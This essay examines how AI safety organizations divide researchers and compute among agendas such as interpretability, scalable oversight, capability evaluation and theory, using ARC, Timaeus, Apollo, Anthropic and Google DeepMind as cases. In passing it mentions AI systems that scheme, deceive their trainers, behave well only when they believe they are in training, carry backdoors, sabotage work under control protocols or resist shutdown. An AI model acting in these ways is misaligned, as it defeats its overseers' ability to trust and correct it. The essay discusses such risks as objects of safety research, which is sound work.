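# How AI safety organizations divide people and compute among competing research agendas

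## What a safety organization divides among its lines of research

AI safety research is technical work that aims to keep AI systems from causing large unintended harm. Independent non-profits, government institutes and teams inside AI companies all do it. These groups have few researchers, limited computing power ("compute") and a long list of ideas to pursue, any of which may turn out not to work. Dividing people and compute among these ideas is a research management problem, versions of which drug companies and corporate laboratories also face.

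Suppose a research director has twelve researchers and a fixed compute budget for the year. The lead of a project on the inner workings of AI models asks for six people and half the compute. The lead of a project on supervising AI systems asks for five people and also half the compute, and the lead of a testing project asks for four people and 30 percent. Together they have requested fifteen people and 130 percent of the compute. The director can cut every request by a fifth to a quarter, turn one lead down, or put nearly everybody on the project she believes in most. Each choice depends on guesses about which ideas will work and how small a team can get before it stops producing anything.

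### Terms

An *agenda* is a line of research based on one idea of how to make AI safe or show that it is safe. The director's first project belongs to one, because all its work assumes that researchers can learn what a model will do by studying its internal computations. A *portfolio* is the set of agendas an organization supports at one time, together with each one's share of people, compute and leaders' attention. The director's group could split its twelve people among three agendas as six, three and three or as ten, one and one, and these would be different portfolios.

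*Concentration* means putting most resources into one agenda, as in the ten-one-one split. *Diversification* means dividing them among agendas that could succeed or fail for different reasons, as the director would by backing both the testing project and the project on inner workings. These reasons matter more than the number of projects. Assigning four people to each of three methods for reading a model's internals would spread the staff evenly, but all three methods would fail if the internals proved too tangled to read.

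A *correlated failure* is the failure of several agendas for the same reason, such as a false assumption they share. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, includes a small agenda called High-Actuation Spaces that starts from this kind of worry. Its proponents point out that much current work assumes later AI will run on the same sort of computation as today's models. If it doesn't, methods that read a model's internal activity and methods that alter it would both stop working.

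*Increasing returns* occur when each added researcher achieves more than the one before, for instance because a team needs a minimum size. A lone engineer who has to build and maintain the test software may never have time to run a test, while a second and third engineer can spend nearly all their time on tests. *Option value* is the value of being able to continue, expand or stop after learning more. Keeping one person on a doubtful agenda lets the director expand it next year without having to recruit a whole new team.

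*Rebalancing* means changing the shares as evidence arrives, for example by moving two people to the testing project after a method for reading models performs worse than a simpler one. A *stopping decision* ends an agenda or cuts its resources sharply. Some of the benefit of any agenda also goes to people outside the project that funded it, which economists call a *spillover*. For example, other groups can build on the tools that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released for tracing computations inside language models.

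There is no agreed size for an agenda. According to the review's *Methodology* page, similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators" may hold one together. At one extreme it places Anthropic's tightly organized work on circuits, and at the other the many people who improve models by adjusting their outputs, who have no leader. Arb Research lists about a dozen separate entries for interpretability alone. An organization that works on four of them could fairly describe itself as either concentrated or diversified, and a claim of diversification means little unless the reader knows which assumptions the agendas share.

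### People, compute and attention

Compute is usually the easiest resource for a director to move. If two teams use the same cluster, a manager can transfer machine time between them within a day, though it will probably take longer at a company that reserves its machines months ahead. But agendas differ in how much compute they need and what kind of access to models they require. Testers have to run a finished model many times. Interpretability researchers need the model's weights (its learned parameters) and its internal activity, which only the developer can provide for a closed model. Theorists may need hardly any compute, so giving them an interpretability team's hours may not help them.

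Researchers move between agendas more slowly than compute does, because much of what makes them productive is specific to their current work. A researcher with three years in interpretability can probably pick up a neighbouring method in weeks or months, but switching to proving theorems about idealized agents would mean starting a new career. Researchers also have views about which work is worth doing, and they may leave if the director moves them against their judgement.

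The names that Arb Research lists under each agenda are a weak hint that supervising several agendas may be easier than doing the daily work of several. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, appears under five agendas, all in interpretability. Rohin Shah, a senior safety researcher at the same company, appears under agendas as far apart as debate between AI systems and tests for scheming. However, the lists only record who is connected with each agenda, so they don't show whether anyone moved between agendas.

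A director can shift her attention from one project to another in an afternoon, but she cannot buy more of it, as she can with staff or compute, and her judgement gets worse as she divides it. An agenda that no leader follows closely can continue for a long time out of habit, because nobody with the power to stop it is reading the results. Each new researcher adds labour but reduces the attention available to the others. Small organizations may reach this limit before they run short of money.

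### Four agendas

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. They break a model into components, describe what each one computes, and check the description by altering the component and observing how this affects the output. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to represent a model's internal activity as a few active features that people may be able to interpret.

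Scalable oversight covers methods of supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily judge unaided. In debate, AI systems argue against each other before a judge, on the theory that a true claim is easier to defend convincingly than a false one. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker model supplies the feedback for training a stronger one.

Dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model has abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or copying itself to new machines. Developers and regulators can use the results to decide which security measures a model already needs.

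Theoretical alignment work uses mathematics and philosophy to establish what it would mean for a very capable system to be safe, and what anyone could prove about it. Some theorists try to define concepts such as agency precisely. Others try to prove that a safety procedure would meet its specification given enough data, training time and network capacity.

The four lines of research differ in how bad a scenario they prepare for, and so do the projects within each line. Arb Research guesses at a "target case" for many agendas, meaning how hard alignment would have to be for the work to matter most. It assigns the full reverse engineering of models to the worst case, where AI systems commonly seek power and deceive their trainers, and work on SAEs to the average case. An organization could use these labels to check whether its research covers more than one scenario. Anthropic has described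 its own research using a similar range of scenarios. The labels are guesses, though, and a researcher on either project might reject them.

### Three settings

Investors and customers fund safety research inside an AI company. Google funds Google DeepMind, for example, and Amazon and Google are among Anthropic's investors. The research lead gets access that outsiders rarely have, including to unreleased models. But executives set headcount and compute, and they can overrule the lead in favour of products or training the next model. Arb Research compared five large companies and found that safety teams make up less than 5 percent of staff at all of them, and less than 1 percent at the company with the smallest share.

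Most of the larger companies are *multi-agenda organizations*, which run several agendas under common leadership. Arb Research lists thirteen safety teams at Anthropic, from interpretability to model welfare, and two at xAI. An executive's formal power over these teams has practical limits. Arb Research quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying of researchers that "they're going to work on what they're going to work on, and that's that."

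An independent non-profit gets most of its money from philanthropic grants. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which paid for the review, is also the funder that appears most often in it, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund supports several of the smaller agendas. The board can overrule or replace the research lead. A funder usually cannot give orders, but it can decline to renew a grant, which may have the same effect on a group of eight people. Where the founder is also the research lead, the board and the funders may be the only people who can say no.

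Many non-profits are *single-agenda organizations*, where nearly all staff work on one agenda. Timaeus, which studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training, is close to this type. When such a group decides whether to stop its agenda, it must also consider whether the organization should continue, because it has no second agenda to move its staff to.

Taxpayers fund government institutes, and ministers and senior officials can overrule the research lead. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A change of government can alter an institute's remit even if the evidence hasn't changed. AISI's own staff work on agendas that include debate, control (getting useful work from AI systems that may be trying to sabotage it) and tests of self-replication. AISI also funds outside researchers. Arb Research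 names it among the funders of research on removing dangerous knowledge from models and of one of the most mathematical agendas in the survey. Its leaders can therefore shift resources between agendas by changing grants as well as by moving staff. They depend largely on AI companies' cooperation to test unreleased models.

### How many agendas, and how many people

The review's edition for the year to 30 November 2025 divides the field into about 70 agendas. For 63 of them, Arb Research estimates the number of full-time-equivalent workers across all organizations. The high end of the estimate is ten or fewer for 18 agendas. The low end is 100 or more for only four: safeguards that block misuse of deployed models, reverse engineering, capability evaluation, and deliberate attacks on models to find their weaknesses. Arb Research separately puts the number of people who improve models by adjusting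 their outputs at over 500 "in some sense".

The spread within the four example agendas is wide:

| Entry in the review | Example agenda | Estimated people, whole field | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse coding, including SAEs | Mechanistic interpretability | 50–100 | 44 |
| Debate | Scalable oversight | no estimate | 6 |
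| Weak-to-strong generalization | Scalable oversight | 2–20 | 4 |
| Capability evaluations | Dangerous-capability evaluation | 100 or more | 34 |
| Evaluations for weapons of mass destruction | Dangerous-capability evaluation | 10–50 | 6 |
| Self-replication evaluations | Dangerous-capability evaluation | 10–20 | 3 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | Theoretical alignment work | 5–10 | 4 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Theoretical alignment work | 3 | 6 |

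A team within one organization is smaller still. Arb Research estimates that 5 to 50 people work on control and names Redwood Research, AISI, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as organizations working on it. An even split would give each of the five between one and ten people. The director with twelve researchers therefore does not have an especially small team, and if she put all of them on the learning-theoretic agenda, its staff would grow fivefold.

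The low ends of the 63 estimates add up to roughly 1,100 people, and the high ends to at least 2,900. These totals are only loose bounds, because the same person can appear under several agendas. The *Methodology* page puts the field's growth at around 20 percent a year, which would make the figures about a fifth higher by late 2026. The number of links in the review grew much faster, from about 300 in the 2024 edition to about 800, but Arb Research attributes part of that increase to searching harder.

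The staffing estimates are uncertain. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information and says that its staff are not specialists in most of the subjects. In a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, someone from AE Studio reported that the three papers listed for the company had invented titles, apparently generated by a language model; the entry now gives the real ones. That mistake is only weak evidence about the staffing figures, but it is a reason to treat each figure as a rough order of magnitude. Even large errors would leave a clear difference between agendas of five people and agendas of a hundred.

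The number of agendas is even less certain, because it depends on who classifies the work. Arb Research split and merged many entries for this edition and expects to do so again. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* warns that its list probably leans towards the areas its author, a postdoctoral researcher, knows best. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international statement from July 2026, uses another scheme, with five areas of work under risk assessment alone.

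Effort is uneven across problems as well as methods. *Orthodox Problems*, a page on the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety website, matches agendas to a list of core difficulties. It lists 24 agendas that could help with the difficulty of specifying human values, and six that could help with the tendency of goal-directed systems to resist shutdown or correction. Having more agendas does not necessarily mean more progress, since several may rest on the same assumption, and some problems may need fewer people.

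With numbers this small, a single director's decision can establish an agenda or leave it without the resources it needs, and people in the field disagree about how she should decide. Some would have her choose one agenda and give it enough people to make progress. Others would have her support several, because nobody yet knows which assumptions will fail. Calculations about spreading effort can support either approach. People also disagree about whether the director should choose at all, or whether the researchers who know the work best should. Whoever chooses will at some point face a year of disappointing results, which may mean that the idea is wrong or only that the problem is hard. People disagree about how quickly researchers should move to other work after such a year, and the record of safety research is more useful for settling this dispute than the others.

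## The case for working on a single agenda

The first argument for putting nearly everybody on one agenda is that researchers take a long time to become useful. A difficult line of research has its own concepts, half-solved problems and failed attempts that nobody has written up, and a newcomer may need a year or more to learn them. Twelve researchers working on the same agenda can teach each other, but if their director splits them six, three and three, each of the smaller teams has only three people to build up this knowledge and loses a third of its members when one resigns.

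Some agendas also produce nothing useful until several results are in place. In 2024, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical work, published *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, with a diagram showing which problems should help to solve which others. Some subproblems combine "conjunctively", meaning researchers must solve all of them to solve the main problem, while for others a single solution is enough. A team too small to solve four conjunctive subproblems may solve two and have nothing it can apply.

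A small team's failure is also weak evidence that its idea is wrong. As an invented example, suppose a director thinks an idea has a 50 percent chance of being right. If it is right, a full team has a 50 percent chance of a clear success within a year, while a half-staffed team has a 10 percent chance. After a year without success, she should lower her estimate to 33 percent if the team was full, but only to 47 percent if it was half-staffed. An organization in this position could run several understaffed agendas for years without learning which ones to stop.

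Having one aim also simplifies hiring and everyday decisions. ARC, for example, could advertise for researchers with a theoretical background. When two projects need the same month of staff time, staff can ask which does more for the shared aim, so they have less reason to take the dispute to the director. This is probably easiest where a founder sets the direction, as Yoshua Bengio does at the non-profit LawZero.

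The founders of Resolution, a multi-agenda non-profit that started in 2026, credit small alignment teams with "research focus, opinionated leadership, distinct cultures, low coordination overhead". They plan to give each of their research directors wide autonomy to keep these strengths. They offer no data, but theirs is some of the better testimony for working on a single agenda, because they chose the opposite arrangement and had little reason to exaggerate the strengths of this one.

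Defenders of single-agenda organizations expect the field as a whole to supply the variety that each organization gives up. Dozens of agendas are under way elsewhere, so a group of ten people may not need a portfolio of its own and can study one idea in depth. Economists and philosophers of science have modelled this division of labour.

### The Alignment Research Center

ARC's staff try to produce formal explanations of how neural networks behave. Arb Research's entry on *Heuristic explanations* estimates that only one to ten people work on this agenda full-time across the whole field. ARC paused hiring in January 2024. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and has returned as its executive director, writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that he expects ARC to grow rapidly within months.

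Researchers usually measure how often a model fails by sampling, which means running it many times and counting the failures. Sampling works poorly for rare failures, since one that occurs once in ten million runs will probably not appear in a million. It also reveals little about failures in situations unlike those tested. For example, a model might tell the truth only when it believes it is in training.

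ARC's researchers want to estimate such quantities by working through the network's computations. Arb Research describes their current target as estimates that are certifiably at least as accurate as sampling. Christiano would then use the explanations to predict how a model will behave in new situations, and build those predictions into the loss function, the score that training is designed to minimize.

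The plan works only if two assumptions hold. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. If simulated billiard balls keep gathering on one side of the table, for example, somebody can eventually work out why. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this general belief the "no coincidence principle". Christiano thinks it very likely holds for neural networks too, although nobody can yet explain them in this way. He can observe that GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, solves a large share of randomly generated maths problems, but he cannot derive that share from how the model works.

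The second assumption is that an explanation is not much harder to find than the behaviour it explains. Training finds complicated behaviours by gradient descent, an automatic search that adjusts the weights a little at a time. ARC's researchers hope that a similar search could find the explanations, if they knew how to set it up. Christiano is somewhat encouraged by the history of mathematics, in which people have found and explained thousands of surprising patterns by hand, but he still rates the chance at "less than 50-50".

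ARC decided against formal proof, which would have given stronger guarantees. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof about a network often has to show that some part of it lacks structure, and that this is extremely difficult. Mathematicians have not managed it even for the digits of π, which appear to follow no pattern. ARC's researchers therefore assume there is no structure until an explanation identifies some, and then revise their estimate.

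Critics have concentrated on the second assumption. In the discussion of David Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), one critic argued that nobody knows how to do "capacity allocation", which roughly means deciding which details of a network to include in a limited explanation. About a year later, someone at ARC conceded in a reply that the organization had no clear view in 2025, but said that the plan had become much more concrete and no longer seemed to need this step.

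The newer plan uses a family of estimators, written G_m(X|π), where X is the quantity to estimate, π is the explanation and m is the amount of compute allowed. For a network with random weights, the estimate should be accurate even if π is empty. For a trained network, π has to account for the structure that training created. This may remove the obstacle the critic had in mind, but somebody still has to find π for trained networks, and Christiano puts the odds of success at that below even.

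ARC does this work instead of most of what other alignment researchers do. Christiano sorts the large majority of that other research into three groups: shaping how models generalize from their training, preventing harmful behaviour through monitoring and control, and detecting misalignment. He considers it valuable and thinks scientific understanding should make up most alignment research. But he expects methods within the first two groups to fail together if they fail, and he guesses there is a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He describes ARC's approach as "the most promising single backup plan" for that case and has made it his main focus, ahead of advising governments and AI developers.

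Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. Including some smaller benefits, he estimates that the next few years of work would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20 percent to 19.6 percent. He is recruiting for ARC, and there is no track record to check his estimate against, but even a quarter of that reduction, 0.1 percentage points, would be a lot for so few people to achieve.

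A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* asked for a less ambitious programme. They suggested that ARC work with other interpretability researchers to improve and test the assumptions behind existing ways of analysing models, instead of treating its own direction as the foundation of a universal theory. This would probably produce useful results sooner, but it would also move ARC's few people into one of the field's best-staffed areas, and ARC would lose much of its value as a backup.

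### Timaeus

Timaeus began in October 2023 with singular learning theory (SLT), which applies algebraic geometry to the way learning systems fit data. Researchers in this area picture training as movement across a landscape, where each position is one setting of the network's weights and the height is the network's error there. According to *Embryology of AI*, from the podcast Cognitive Revolution, the theory's core premise is that the training data determines the shape of this landscape.

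In the theory, a region of the landscape has a score of roughly nL + λ log n, where n is the number of training examples, L is the error in that region, and λ, the learning coefficient, is lower for simpler solutions. Learning favours the region with the lowest score. With few examples, it can favour a simple but inaccurate solution. As n grows, the first term increases faster than the second, and learning shifts to a more accurate but more complicated solution. Timaeus's researchers look for these transitions during training, an approach they call developmental interpretability.

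The formula describes an idealized learner, while engineers train real networks by gradient descent, so the mathematics could have been correct and still useless in practice. In its first progress report, Timaeus said its main uncertainty was whether it could estimate the theory's central quantities in large enough models, and whether the theory's predictions would hold for realistic models, especially language models.

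In its account of 2024, Timaeus reported that it had published a series of papers confirming key predictions and had extended its main techniques to models with billions of parameters. It considered its main worries about tractability settled. This self-assessment concerns whether researchers can make the measurements, which is easier than using them to make a model safer.

The same account describes how Timaeus had diversified its research so that it could be useful over a range of timelines. According to Timaeus's job advertisement, some staff would apply the techniques to larger language models, some would develop the theory, and others would look for near-term uses, such as detecting backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour) or measuring how easily someone could reverse a model's safety training. These projects hedge against uncertainty about how much time is left, but they all use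 SLT, so they still depend on SLT being helpful.

Timaeus put off other lines of research at first, though it expected to broaden its agenda over time. It also dropped projects within its own agenda. After donors on the funding site Manifund only partly funded one proposal, and other work opened new possibilities, Timaeus's staff skipped to the last project on the list, a set of tests based on an understanding of how models work, which they built with the UK institute AISI. Such a change is fairly easy in a single-agenda organization, since the staff can use what they already know.

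In 2025, Timaeus still based its case mainly on theory. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) compared AI with the steam engine, which needed a scientific explanation before engineers could prevent disasters. He presented the theory as a way to interpret models after training and to align them.

In June 2026, researchers from Timaeus and AISI's alignment team founded a non-profit called Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). It later changed its name to Resolution. Four of its seven founders came from Timaeus, including its head of research, Daniel Murfet, who had given up a tenured post to work on SLT for alignment.

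Resolution's founders explain the move partly by a limit of SLT. Developers might use the theory to decide when to intervene in training to influence a model's behaviour, but they cannot use it to decide what that behaviour should be. Scalable oversight, which the AISI researchers worked on, could help with the second decision. The founders had spent more than two and a half years finding out that SLT worked well enough to continue, and had concluded that it was not enough on its own.

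The merger is evidence against staying with one agenda indefinitely. It is weaker evidence against starting with one, because Timaeus's researchers developed the techniques they brought to Resolution through years of work on a single agenda.

### How ARC and Apollo narrowed

ARC once had two agendas. Besides its theorists, it housed a team called ARC Evals that tested what AI models could do on their own. In 2023 the team left to become METR, a separate non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems. METR described the move as the end of an "incubation period", so ARC had apparently supported the team while it grew. There is no sign that ARC gave up evaluations because it was disappointed with them.

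The two groups' staff had little expertise in common. METR has advertised for machine learning engineers and for people who can write and test tasks for AI agents, whereas ARC looks for theorists. After the split, each could hire and plan for one kind of work, and neither had to divide its budget between theory and testing.

Apollo Research, which studies AI systems that might deceive their developers, narrowed less completely. In 2023 it had an evaluations team and an interpretability team, each with its own leads. Its *18-month update* (2024) gave no sign that it would end its interpretability work. The interpretability team was developing a method for breaking a network's weights into simple parts, and had some encouraging results on toy models. Apollo's leaders wanted to add people and projects. They argued that most interpretability research followed the directions of the large AI companies,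 and the field needed an outside group whose work was less correlated with theirs.

Apollo was also looking for a large funder to support this, and reported that fundraising took a lot of time away from research and management. The *Apollo Update May 2026* lists three areas of work: research on scheming (AI systems secretly pursuing aims of their own), monitoring of coding agents, and governance. It no longer lists interpretability. Lee Sharkey, who had led Apollo's interpretability work, now runs a team at Goodfire, an AI company. According to his MATS profile, the team works on similar ways of breaking down a network's parameters.

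No title on Apollo Research's list of updates announces an end to its interpretability work. When Apollo became a public benefit corporation in January 2026, it said it was putting more into research, evaluations and governance and setting up a separate product team. Sharkey's departure, the lack of a large funder, or demand for the other work could each explain the change, but these are guesses.

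Apollo is better described as concentrating on a problem than on an agenda. It did not simply replace interpretability with evaluations. In the May 2026 update, evaluations are its second priority in scheming research, after studying whether and how scheming will arise in future models, on the grounds that tests of today's models cannot show what the next generation will do. Apollo's three areas address related dangers by different means, and its monitors could catch a misbehaving coding agent even if the research on future models produced no useful results.

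The work that left each organization continued elsewhere under people who wanted to lead it. This is some evidence that the field can supply the variety that a single group lacks. But these are only two cases, and an agenda that nobody picked up would be harder to notice.

### If the central assumption is false

The main objection to a single agenda is that one false assumption can undermine all of the organization's work. If explanations of trained networks are far harder to find than the behaviours themselves, ARC's estimators and its researchers' specialized training will lose most of their value together. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution and was chief scientist at AISI, sees this risk as a reason to diversify. In *Reflections on AISI* he writes that his group has no "single bet that is all that likely to work". Christiano's figure of 10 percent is consistent with that, but he draws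 a different conclusion.

Christiano replies that if every safety project with similar resources were as promising as ARC, some would succeed and the overall risk would fall greatly. If ten independent projects each have a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 percent. The chance is lower if the projects all depend on the same assumption. If that assumption has an even chance of being false, and each project has a 20 percent chance of success when it is true, each still has a 10 percent chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to about 45 percent.

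According to Christiano, much current alignment research is correlated in this way. That makes a group with an unusual assumption more valuable to the field, but it also means the group cannot count on others to succeed where it fails. Resolution's founders add that separate organizations may exchange ideas only every six months or so, which leaves few exchanges if superintelligence is a few years away.

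The field's variety also depends on funders who will pay for many small groups. Resolution's founders expected one large organization to raise money more easily than several small ones, and they have since announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Timaeus could not raise the full amount it sought in its Manifund proposal. Resolution's founders say they will advocate for smaller groups to funders and may pass grant money on to them, but a small group would then depend partly on an organization that competes with it for staff.

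Christiano also replies that ARC's bet is specific enough that, if it fails, there is a significant probability that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months. Losing a year of a small team's work is bearable if its leaders accept the result. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Redwood Research have each had to decide whether to accept such a result. Timaeus's experience suggests that the result may be less clear. Timaeus reports that the predictions it tested mostly held up, so a rule of stopping only when the central assumption fails would have kept its researchers on the same agenda.

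## The case for covering several scenarios at once

A research director who doesn't know how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe can prepare for several possibilities. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the clearest plan of this kind from an AI company. Anthropic's staff found it very difficult to predict how AI systems would behave even in the near future, and harder still to predict whether much more capable systems would be safe. So they adopted a "portfolio approach", choosing research that would help at different levels of difficulty.

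### Anthropic's three scenarios

In the *optimistic* scenarios, existing techniques are already largely sufficient. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and Constitutional AI, in which an AI system gives the feedback by following written principles. The main dangers would then be misuse and social disruption, and Anthropic said it might shift effort towards helping policymakers deal with the disruption.

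In the *intermediate* scenarios, advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Anthropic would identify the risks, look for safe ways to train powerful systems, and spread those methods to other developers.

In the *pessimistic* scenarios, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic would collect evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent disaster, and would "sound the alarm". If the problem were slightly easier, Anthropic might instead focus on safety research while AI progress halted.

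Anthropic listed six research directions and matched most of them to scenarios, partly in the post and partly in a long reply by a staff member in the comments. Scalable oversight and process-oriented learning were meant to extend existing techniques from the optimistic scenarios towards the intermediate ones. In process-oriented learning, trainers reward a model for taking steps that people understand and approve, rather than for reaching the right result by any means.

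Two other directions, testing for dangerous failure modes and understanding how models generalize from their training data, would help in many of the pessimistic scenarios. Testing could include, for example, deliberately training a small model to deceive so that researchers can study it safely. The sixth direction, societal impacts and evaluations, seems to fit the optimistic scenarios best, although Anthropic did not assign it to any scenario.

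Anthropic considered mechanistic interpretability the best hope in the harder intermediate scenarios, and also wanted it for recognizing a pessimistic one. If the work on oversight and process-oriented learning appears to succeed, and the resulting model passes even very hard tests, the model may be safe or it may be good at pretending. Tests of its behaviour can hardly distinguish the two, but a researcher who could read the model's computations might be able to. Anthropic called interpretability "a big, risky bet" and said it would change direction if other work looked more promising. More generally, it expected to adjust its "resource allocation" rapidly as it learned which scenario it was in.

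An Anthropic employee wrote in a comment reply that the company's 2023 research was "in some ways more invested in optimistic scenarios". The employee argued that work on fairly easy scenarios might raise the chance of a good outcome from, say, 20 percent to 30 percent. Researchers also learn from trying the obvious methods first, and they need working versions of those methods before they can study how the methods fail.

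The first of these arguments depends on how likely each scenario is. Suppose one project would raise the chance of a good outcome by 10 percentage points in the intermediate scenarios, and another would raise it by 4 points in the pessimistic ones. If all three groups of scenarios are equally likely, the first project adds 3.3 points overall and the second adds 1.3. If the pessimistic scenarios instead have a probability of 80 percent and the intermediate ones 15 percent, the first project adds 1.5 points and the second adds 3.2. Two directors who agree about what each project would achieve could therefore still have good reason to staff them differently if they disagree about how likely the scenarios are.

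Anthropic's post didn't give probabilities for the scenarios or the share of staff and compute for each direction. In the comments, the employee declined to give an official distribution but said that staff views averaged out to close to "a uniform prior", or about a third for each scenario. Without published staff shares, outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic's research matched those odds.

The six directions also share the assumption that later AI systems will work like today's large language models. Nearly all the work consists of experiments on these models, and Anthropic argued that some safety methods can only work on large models. Its portfolio covers several levels of difficulty but mostly one kind of AI, so several directions could fail together if later systems work differently.

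### Krakovna's coverage rule

In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017), AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna proposed judging a line of research by whether it helps cover the range of reasonable assumptions. Groups differ, for instance, over how similar future AI will be to today's systems and whether engineers should define a goal explicitly or have a system learn it from data.

Her example was MIRI. She acknowledged its research was controversial, but considered it quite useful because no other group was exploring the same combination of assumptions. She also listed assumptions that too few people were working on, including that general AI might consist of many separately trained parts, some of which could act as checks on others, and that it might use less popular learning algorithms.

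Anthropic also wrote about filling gaps, but it meant gaps in its own research, whereas Krakovna meant gaps in the whole field. The two rules can therefore favour different projects. The table applies them to four projects that neither Anthropic nor Krakovna rated in this way, using the state of the field in late 2025:

| Project | Case under Anthropic's scenarios | Case under Krakovna's rule |
|---|---|---|
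| Improving Constitutional AI | Strong: could help a lot if alignment is fairly easy | Weak: hundreds of people already adjust models' outputs |
| Reverse engineering large language models | Strong: useful in hard scenarios, and for recognizing them | Weak: 100 to 200 people already work on it |
| Mathematical theory of an idealized agent | Weak: far from experiments on real models | Strong: few groups share its assumptions |
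| Safety of AI built from separately trained parts | Weak, unless such systems start to look likely | Strong if the gap Krakovna found in 2017 is still open |

Each rule has a weakness that the other could correct. If five companies used Anthropic's scenarios and had similar views about their likelihood, all five might choose the same projects. Krakovna's rule would prevent this, but it doesn't specify how many people a director should assign to an assumption, or how unlikely the assumption must be before she can ignore it. It also weakens the case for a successful project as soon as other groups copy that project.

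Krakovna was writing about how research teams could cover the problem between them, and she ended with advice to grantmakers. A funder can see much of the field and pay for what is missing. The director of a twelve-person team knows less about other groups' plans, and her staff may not have the skills to do the missing work. The director could use scenarios to decide which problems matter, then use Krakovna's rule to choose between two projects that look about equally good.

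### Google DeepMind's changing set of bets

In 2022, DeepMind had two alignment teams. The Alignment Team studied how to stop AI systems from knowingly acting against their designers' wishes, and the Scalable Alignment Team studied how to make systems do what people want when people find it hard to judge whether they are doing so. These teams developed into the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which works on severe risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. In a 2024 discussion, someone from Google DeepMind put the team's size at 30 to 50 people, not counting colleagues who work on the safety of current products.

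Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, described three "big bets": amplified oversight, their name for scalable oversight; frontier safety, which includes testing models for dangerous capabilities and planning how to respond; and mechanistic interpretability, which they hoped would support the other two. Staff also tried smaller projects to find new bets. After one of these, a study of how networks learn, the team decided not to invest more in that area because most of the hoped-for safety benefits had not appeared.

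These bets were more like parts of one plan than preparations for different scenarios. For example, frontier safety work could reveal that a model was dangerous, but the team would still need oversight or another method to make it safe. Shah and his co-authors admitted that the bets "do not necessarily add up to a systematic way of addressing risk". Even if oversight worked perfectly during training, a model might behave differently in unfamiliar situations.

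The team then worked out a more systematic plan. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) divides severe harms into four areas by cause: misuse, in which a person deliberately uses AI to do harm; misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly does something its developer did not intend; mistakes, in which the system causes harm it did not foresee; and structural risks, which come from interactions among many people, organizations or AI systems. The plan covers misuse and misalignment. The team left out mistakes because it expects ordinary safety engineering to make severe ones much less likely, and structural risks because they often require new norms or institutions.

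The team planned two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train a model that does what they intend. They then monitor it and restrict its access, as a security team would with an untrusted employee. This is a hedge because the second defence can prevent harm if the first fails.

The team said that powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so it favoured methods that engineers can quickly add to current training. It considered approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees but was not sure they would be ready in time. It also assumed that capabilities would not make large, sudden jumps relative to the compute and research effort behind them, which let it plan for the next few generations of models and leave the new risks of superintelligence for later. If that assumption is wrong, a large jump could defeat both lines of defence at once.

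Krakovna co-wrote the paper. A plan with such narrow assumptions still fits her 2017 rule, as long as other groups study what it leaves out. In a February 2025 Google DeepMind post, Rohin Shah, who leads the team, wrote that its research should draw on the company's advantages, such as access to the best models, or produce methods for the company to use. For other important work, he was more likely to suggest that staff collaborate with outside researchers. This lets the team support more lines of research than it staffs.

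In July 2026, the team described seven areas of research. Shah and Farquhar (2026) reported in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that frontier safety work had spread to many other teams at Google. The interpretability researchers had moved most of their effort away from sparse autoencoders after disappointing results. The team had also started an area called Deep Alignment, whose researchers work closely with the developers of Google's current Gemini models.

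Deep Alignment reversed an earlier choice. In the 2024 discussion, the Google DeepMind commenter guessed that working only on present-day safety practice would slow the team's research roughly tenfold. By 2026, Shah and Farquhar thought current models were probably similar enough to the ones that will speed up AI research that progress on current models would carry over. They also wanted to cover the possibility that the next Gemini models will drive that research, in which case those models need to be aligned. This approach also covers several scenarios, but they differ in how much time is left rather than in how hard the problem is.

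The team relies heavily on reading a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning that the model writes down before it answers, but it also has a fallback. If future models stop reasoning in readable text, the team expects to depend next on control methods, and it sees preparing for such models as a key goal of its interpretability research.

Farquhar and Shah (2026) wrote in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that the team's older focus on future systems had probably made it late to useful work on present ones. Their example was research inspired by the persona selection model, which Anthropic had published in February to explain why AI assistants behave like people. Anthropic had covered something that Google DeepMind missed, which gives some support to Krakovna's view that different groups should start from different assumptions.

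### What became of Anthropic's six directions

Anthropic's later publications are a partial test of whether it kept its promise to move resources. Its *Alignment Science Blog* lists one team's work from 2022 to July 2026, and its research page shows the number of posts by each research team. Arb Research's 2025 list of safety teams shows some of Anthropic's internal structure.

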